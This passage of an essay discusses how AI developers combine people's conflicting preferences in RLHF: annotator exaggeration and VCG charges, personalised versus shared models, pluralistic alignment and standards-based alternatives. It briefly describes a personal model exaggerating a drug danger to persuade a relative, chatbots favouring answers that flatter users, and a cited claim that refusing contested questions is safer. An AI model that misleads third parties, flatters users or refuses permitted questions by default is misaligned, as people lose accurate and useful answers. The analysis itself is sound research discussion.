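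The 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, since MaxMin-RLHF appears to have had equal numbers of users from each group. Group B's win rate on the first dataset rises by 7 points when the single reward model gets balanced data, and by another 8 with MaxMin-RLHF. About half of the improvement could therefore come from balancing the data. MaxMin-RLHF does better than the balanced model for every group in the table. However, the other gains are 1 to 3 points, and even the 8-point gain is within the 14-point margin of error.

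The objective also depends on the zero point of each group's scores, which Bradley–Terry models don't fix. If a developer adds 100 to every score in the pupils' reward model, the model still predicts the same choices, but the pupils will probably never count as the worst-off group. She could avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. But she would still need to decide whether a gain of 1 for each group means that pupils and students benefit equally, or only that they choose equally consistently.

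### Exaggerated feedback

People who know their ratings will affect a chatbot may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five annotators rate a response from 0 to 10, and each wants the average to be as close as possible to their own honest rating. One thinks it deserves 6 and the other four think it deserves 2. If everyone is honest, the average is 2.8. If the first annotator reports 10 instead, the average rises to 3.6, which is closer to what she wants. The others then have a reason to report 0. When everyone exaggerates, the ratings show who is for and against the response but no longer how strongly they feel.

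Asking only for rankings doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for picking one winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards lying, if at least three options can win and no single person always decides the result.

Rules that protect the worst-off can be even easier to exploit. Park and colleagues consider annotators who report what probability a chatbot should give each of two answers. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone reports for each answer, then rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Suppose one annotator prefers 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, while everyone else prefers 20% and 80%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If the first annotator instead reports about 87% and 13%, the result is the 60% and 40% she wanted. This works no matter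 how many other annotators there are, whereas with an ordinary average her influence would shrink as the group grew.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose charging each annotator for the loss she causes the others. The developer chooses the result that minimises everyone's total distance from their reported preferences. Each annotator then pays

(others' total distance from the chosen result) − (the lowest total they could have had without her)

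This adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists designed to make honest bidding the best strategy in auctions.

The five annotators show how it works if distance means the squared difference between two ratings, because the result that minimises the total is then the average. The table gives the first annotator's costs:

| Her report | Average | Her distance from 6, squared | Her charge | Total cost to her |
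|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 16.00 | 0 | 16.00 |
| 6 (honest) | 2.8 | 10.24 | 2.56 | 12.80 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.76 | 10.24 | 16.00 |

A person who exaggerates her preferences moves the average closer to her view, but her charge rises by more than she gains. The charge makes her bear the loss she causes others as well as her own. The developer minimises the same total, so she does best by reporting honestly.

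The charge is harder to defend as fair. The honest dissenter pays 2.56, while each of the four who agree pays 0.16. A developer would also have to convert distance into money, and the same charge burdens a poor annotator more than a rich one, so the developer would again have to compare one person's loss with another's. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays annotators. Their experiments tested reward models for different people and ways of combining rewards, but did not test whether people respond to the charges as the theory predicts.

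Paid annotators probably exaggerate less, since they may never use the chatbot they help to train. Exaggeration is more likely among users who rely on the chatbot they are rating, and among campaigners who know their ratings will affect how it answers political questions.

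## Whether to aggregate preferences at all

Any rule for combining preferences can leave somebody with an answer they didn't want. Some researchers conclude that developers should stop looking for a better rule and instead give each person their own model, keep several answers, or train chatbots on standards that don't come from preferences. Others think a single shared model is worth having if developers are open about how they combined people's views.

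### A model for each person

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for her on all three. A personal model would learn what she wants, for example by estimating her preference weights from a few choices.

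Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That is plausible when a pupil gets a simple explanation and a doctoral student gets a technical one, since neither has a reason to mind what the other reads. As evidence, she cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a person's past data in tasks such as writing a headline in that person's style. But LaMP only measures how well a model suits its user, and nobody else has a stake in the headline, so these gains don't show whether other people could lose.

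Suppose the daughter whose mother takes warfarin asks her personal model for a message persuading her mother to see a doctor. The daughter likes forceful arguments, so the model writes one that exaggerates the danger. Her mother, who hates seeing doctors, may have a personal model too, but it doesn't affect what her daughter sends her. The message benefits the daughter but leaves her mother worse off, so this is not a Pareto improvement.

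Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model would adapt things that mainly affect the user, such as tone and length. The rules for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people would be the same for everyone. On topics that involve people's values, the model could adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has learned about them.

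The rule on accuracy would prevent the exaggeration, but it doesn't settle how forceful a truthful message should be. Tone is on the list of things to personalise, but here the mother will read the message. Whether tone affects other people depends on the request, so a developer can't classify it the same way every time. If messages to relatives must follow a common rule, somebody has to aggregate preferences by weighing daughters' wishes against mothers'. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. This is a sensible process, but it still involves making a collective choice.

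Personal models might also reinforce a user's existing views. Suppose a user picks the answer that agrees with her politics in 70% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices scores the answers that agree with her higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If both kinds of answer start out equally likely and β is 3, the trained chatbot agrees with her 93% of the time. She then sees an opposing answer in about one reply in 14, although she preferred the opposing answer in three comparisons out of ten. If the developer keeps training on her choices, she will also have fewer chances to pick one.

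Gârbacea accepts this risk. She also worries about value lock-in, where people stop revising their values because a comfortable chatbot no longer challenges them. She proposes requiring some diversity of viewpoints and learning what people want their preferences to be, since many don't want to live in a filter bubble. But someone would have to decide which viewpoints to include, and filter bubbles may do the most harm to people who are happy in them.

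She also points out that shared models can narrow opinion. She cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. So a developer can't avoid influencing opinion by refusing to personalise.

Wu and Bodhwani separate personalisation from pluralism. A system could predict every user's choices accurately without showing any of them that other people disagree.

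### Several answers instead of one

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims for systems that preserve disagreement. The table applies them to the widow who asks a chatbot whether she will see her husband again.

| Aim | What the model should do | Answer to the widow |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Give all the reasonable answers | Sets out religious and secular views |
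| Steerable pluralism | Follow a stated perspective faithfully | Answers from a Catholic perspective if she asks for one |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a chosen population would | Gives a religious answer 60% of the time if 60% of that population would |

The first aim is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second test is risky on factual questions, since many people may wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, such as safety rules, and warn about false balance, where a weak view appears as well supported as a strong one. One remedy is to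 say how much support each view has, although they note that language models have struggled to do this.

Earlier systems combined the output of several models to cover a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to produce several perspectives by itself.

A steerable model can suit people whose views its defaults don't reflect, but it may give them a stereotype of those views. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to steer models by showing them examples of a group's answers. A language model had inferred these examples without human help, by searching for the set of answers that were easiest to predict from one another. The researchers then tested whether the steered model could predict the most common answer to survey questions in different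 countries.

With the inferred examples, the largest Llama model tested was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey. Both results were roughly eight points higher than the result from naming only the country. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, but didn't change significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. In a test on American political groups, accuracy improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

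The survey test also aggregates preferences, because it counts only each country's most common answer as correct. A model that attributed the most common answer to every Brazilian would get a perfect score for Brazil.

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll, because the output should match how the population's opinions split. It suits advice less well, because each user gets a single answer sampled from that distribution. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model built this way would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that nobody knows which population a general chatbot should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a population's opinions may reflect existing inequalities and that they change over time.

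### Reward models that divide as people do

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward function with a small weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then trains a separate policy on each function.

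An ensemble can even reproduce the cycle of majorities in the widow's case, which no single score can do. It needs one function for each of the three groups, each weighted one third.

A few functions can represent a large population quite well. If a developer could pick k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error in the predicted share for any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error would be 10 percentage points or less, however many annotators there were. In practice, however, nobody observes a person's whole reward function. The researchers also prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt where every share is known.

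They therefore used a shortcut, fitting the first function to the annotators' vote shares and each later function to the remaining errors, and adjusting the weights as they went. They built ensembles of eight functions this way for four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ensembles of only two to four functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function could, and the gains levelled off at about six.

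The comparison favours the ensembles because it assumes a single function predicts that everyone prefers the higher-scoring response. If 70% of annotators prefer A, that prediction has a squared error of 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of ln(7/3) would predict 70% exactly. So the experiment shows that a few rankings describe a divided population better than one ranking does, but not that they predict its votes better than one set of Bradley–Terry scores.

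An ensemble could also include a function that represents extreme views. The researchers prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but they define an outlier as a function that disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible function does. In MultiPref, the average majority was 63%, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time. A function that always chose the minority's preference would disagree only 63% of the time, so no function counts as an outlier on data this divided, and the theorem doesn't protect against extreme functions.

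The developer still has to decide how to use the policies. She could show users all the answers, either separately or merged, pick the policy that best matches what a user asks for, or draw one at random according to the weights. These three options correspond to Sorensen and colleagues' three aims. Halpern and colleagues caution that matching the population may be wrong for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. This is a large exception, since the method is meant to handle disagreement.

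### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

A model can match a population's split perfectly while misrepresenting everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups and a question with two possible answers:

| Group | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 20% |
| Second half | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

A developer who checked only the last row would find no error, even though the model is off by 60 points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have found it in a real system.

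Something similar can happen to an ensemble fitted without knowing who made each choice. Suppose half the population wants religious answers about both death and marriage, and the other half wants secular answers about both. The ensemble could contain one function that favours religious answers about death and secular ones about marriage, and another that does the opposite. With equal weights, it would be perfectly calibrated, but neither function would match anyone's views.

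Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many mixtures produce the same vote shares, and they don't claim to recover real groups. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants varied answers. But if she asked users to choose the function closest to their own views, everyone in this example would get the wrong kind of answer on one of the two topics.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a related result from tests of models that make decisions for organisations. In one domain, the models' final decisions were similarly accurate, so checking only those decisions would have missed large differences in how closely the models' decision processes matched an organisation's values.

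One remedy is to check each group separately, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that smaller groups leave fewer people to check against. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, while the margin for a subgroup of 25 is about 20 points.

### Standards instead of preferences

Keeping several answers still assumes that people's preferences are the right thing to represent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and change them as they learn. People also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. A woman who has never been able to afford a doctor may say she prefers not to see one, and a chatbot that simply satisfied this preference might not help her.

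"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where a single score can work because people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort. For broader systems, it proposes replacing preferences with standards suited to the system's role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

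Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly this way, because developers usually ask annotators whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. An annotator who hates seeing doctors can still recognise good medical advice. Asking which answer a good pharmacist would give may therefore produce less disagreement than asking people which answer they like.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preferences as the target, but they distrust negotiation because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. They propose a floor that no preference can override: a model should be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, it could adapt to local language and customs, and to real differences in values, such as how to weigh individual choice against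 family duty.

Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are limits in this scheme, so the model can't trade them for better results. For example, it may not exaggerate a drug's benefits even if the lie would persuade a patient to take it.

Kazeev and Phan's main evidence is that what people say they want often differs from what they reward. People say they value accuracy, but they often give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan also list widespread views that they think AI systems should not endorse. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In some countries a majority believe this, and a model that matched local opinion there would endorse it.

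But the floor doesn't clearly rule this out. Kazeev and Phan report that physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. In those places, a chatbot could accurately describe the harms, honestly recommend against hitting a child, and then lawfully answer a parent who still wanted to know how. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's own goal, which here is obedience. They allow further safety rules against lawful but harmful answers, but a developer who adds one here is judging that the child's interests outweigh the parent's wishes, and the four standards don't provide that judgement.

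Critics also say the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan admit that their choice comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each standard has a test outside public opinion. The facts determine whether a claim is accurate, for instance, but nothing comparable determines the right view of gender roles. This is a good reason not to settle factual questions by vote, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The argument is less convincing for lawfulness, because a test can show that officials apply a law predictably, but not how much that matters if the law is unjust.

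LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment always raises the questions of whom a system is aligned for and at what cost. He treats these as governance questions that better engineering can't settle alone. Both proposals for standards face them, because somebody has to choose who takes part in the negotiation, or who writes the minimum standard and decides how strictly to apply it.

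Negotiators may also fail to agree. If the three groups in the widow example had to choose a rule for answering her question, each could propose its favourite response, and majority voting would produce the same cycle as before. Requiring unanimity would avoid the cycle but give every group a veto, so the result might depend on what the chatbot does when the groups can't agree. Even if they agreed on a standard, such as respect for the mother's choices, they could still disagree about how to apply it.

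Choosing standards still requires aggregation, but sometimes in an easier form, because people who want different answers may accept the same rule. For example, religious and secular people might agree that a chatbot shouldn't press its view on a grieving stranger. People can also read a written rule, argue about it and ask for changes, which is much harder with a score learned from thousands of clicks. I find this the best argument for standards, even if preferences are still part of the evidence for choosing them.

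### The case for one shared model

When people disagree, developers can sometimes build separate AI systems instead of combining everyone's preferences in one. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up to eat in different places. But some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A national government, for example, may need one system that affects all its citizens, and Conitzer and colleagues compare adopting two to splitting the country. They add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, or come into conflict if they had to interact while pursuing different goals.

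Common rules also make a system more predictable. Two people in the same position should get the same answer about whether they qualify for a public benefit. An auditor can test one set of rules more easily than millions of personal models. Gârbacea replies that shared models already behave inconsistently from user to user, and that personalisation within limits would keep the most important rules the same for everyone. She may be right about today's models, but personalisation would make it harder to tell whether a difference between two users' answers was a mistake.

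The main objection to a shared model is that it settles disagreements in a way nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues would make the choice explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury of several people ranks the same responses, a specified voting rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate each response, then simulates a representative sample of everyone affected and combines the predicted ratings using a chosen rule.

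The second proposal can correct for unrepresentative annotators. Suppose 70% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer response A, and the affected population is evenly split between young and old. If 80% of the annotators are young, 62% of their pooled votes go to A. Giving the age groups equal weight brings the figure to 50%. But the correction depends on accurate predictions. If the model swapped the two groups' views, the total would still be 50%, and the developer would be mistaken about which group disliked response A.

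Publishing the voting rule lets people see which one the developer used and argue for another, but it doesn't make the results fair, since three reasonable rules can pick three different winners from the same rankings. A jury of ten also needs ten times as many judgements as one person would, because every member ranks every set of responses.

A shared model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, distinguished rules that users cannot override from defaults that they can. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise sets a few absolute limits and lets businesses and users adjust many other behaviours. Both resemble personalisation within limits, so much of the practical disagreement is about where to set the limits and which defaults to choose.

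Defaults matter most for people who reveal little about themselves. If the widow asks one question without mentioning her beliefs, the chatbot has no personal preferences to follow and no stated perspective to adopt. The developer has then chosen the default answer for her and for everyone else who asks in the same way.
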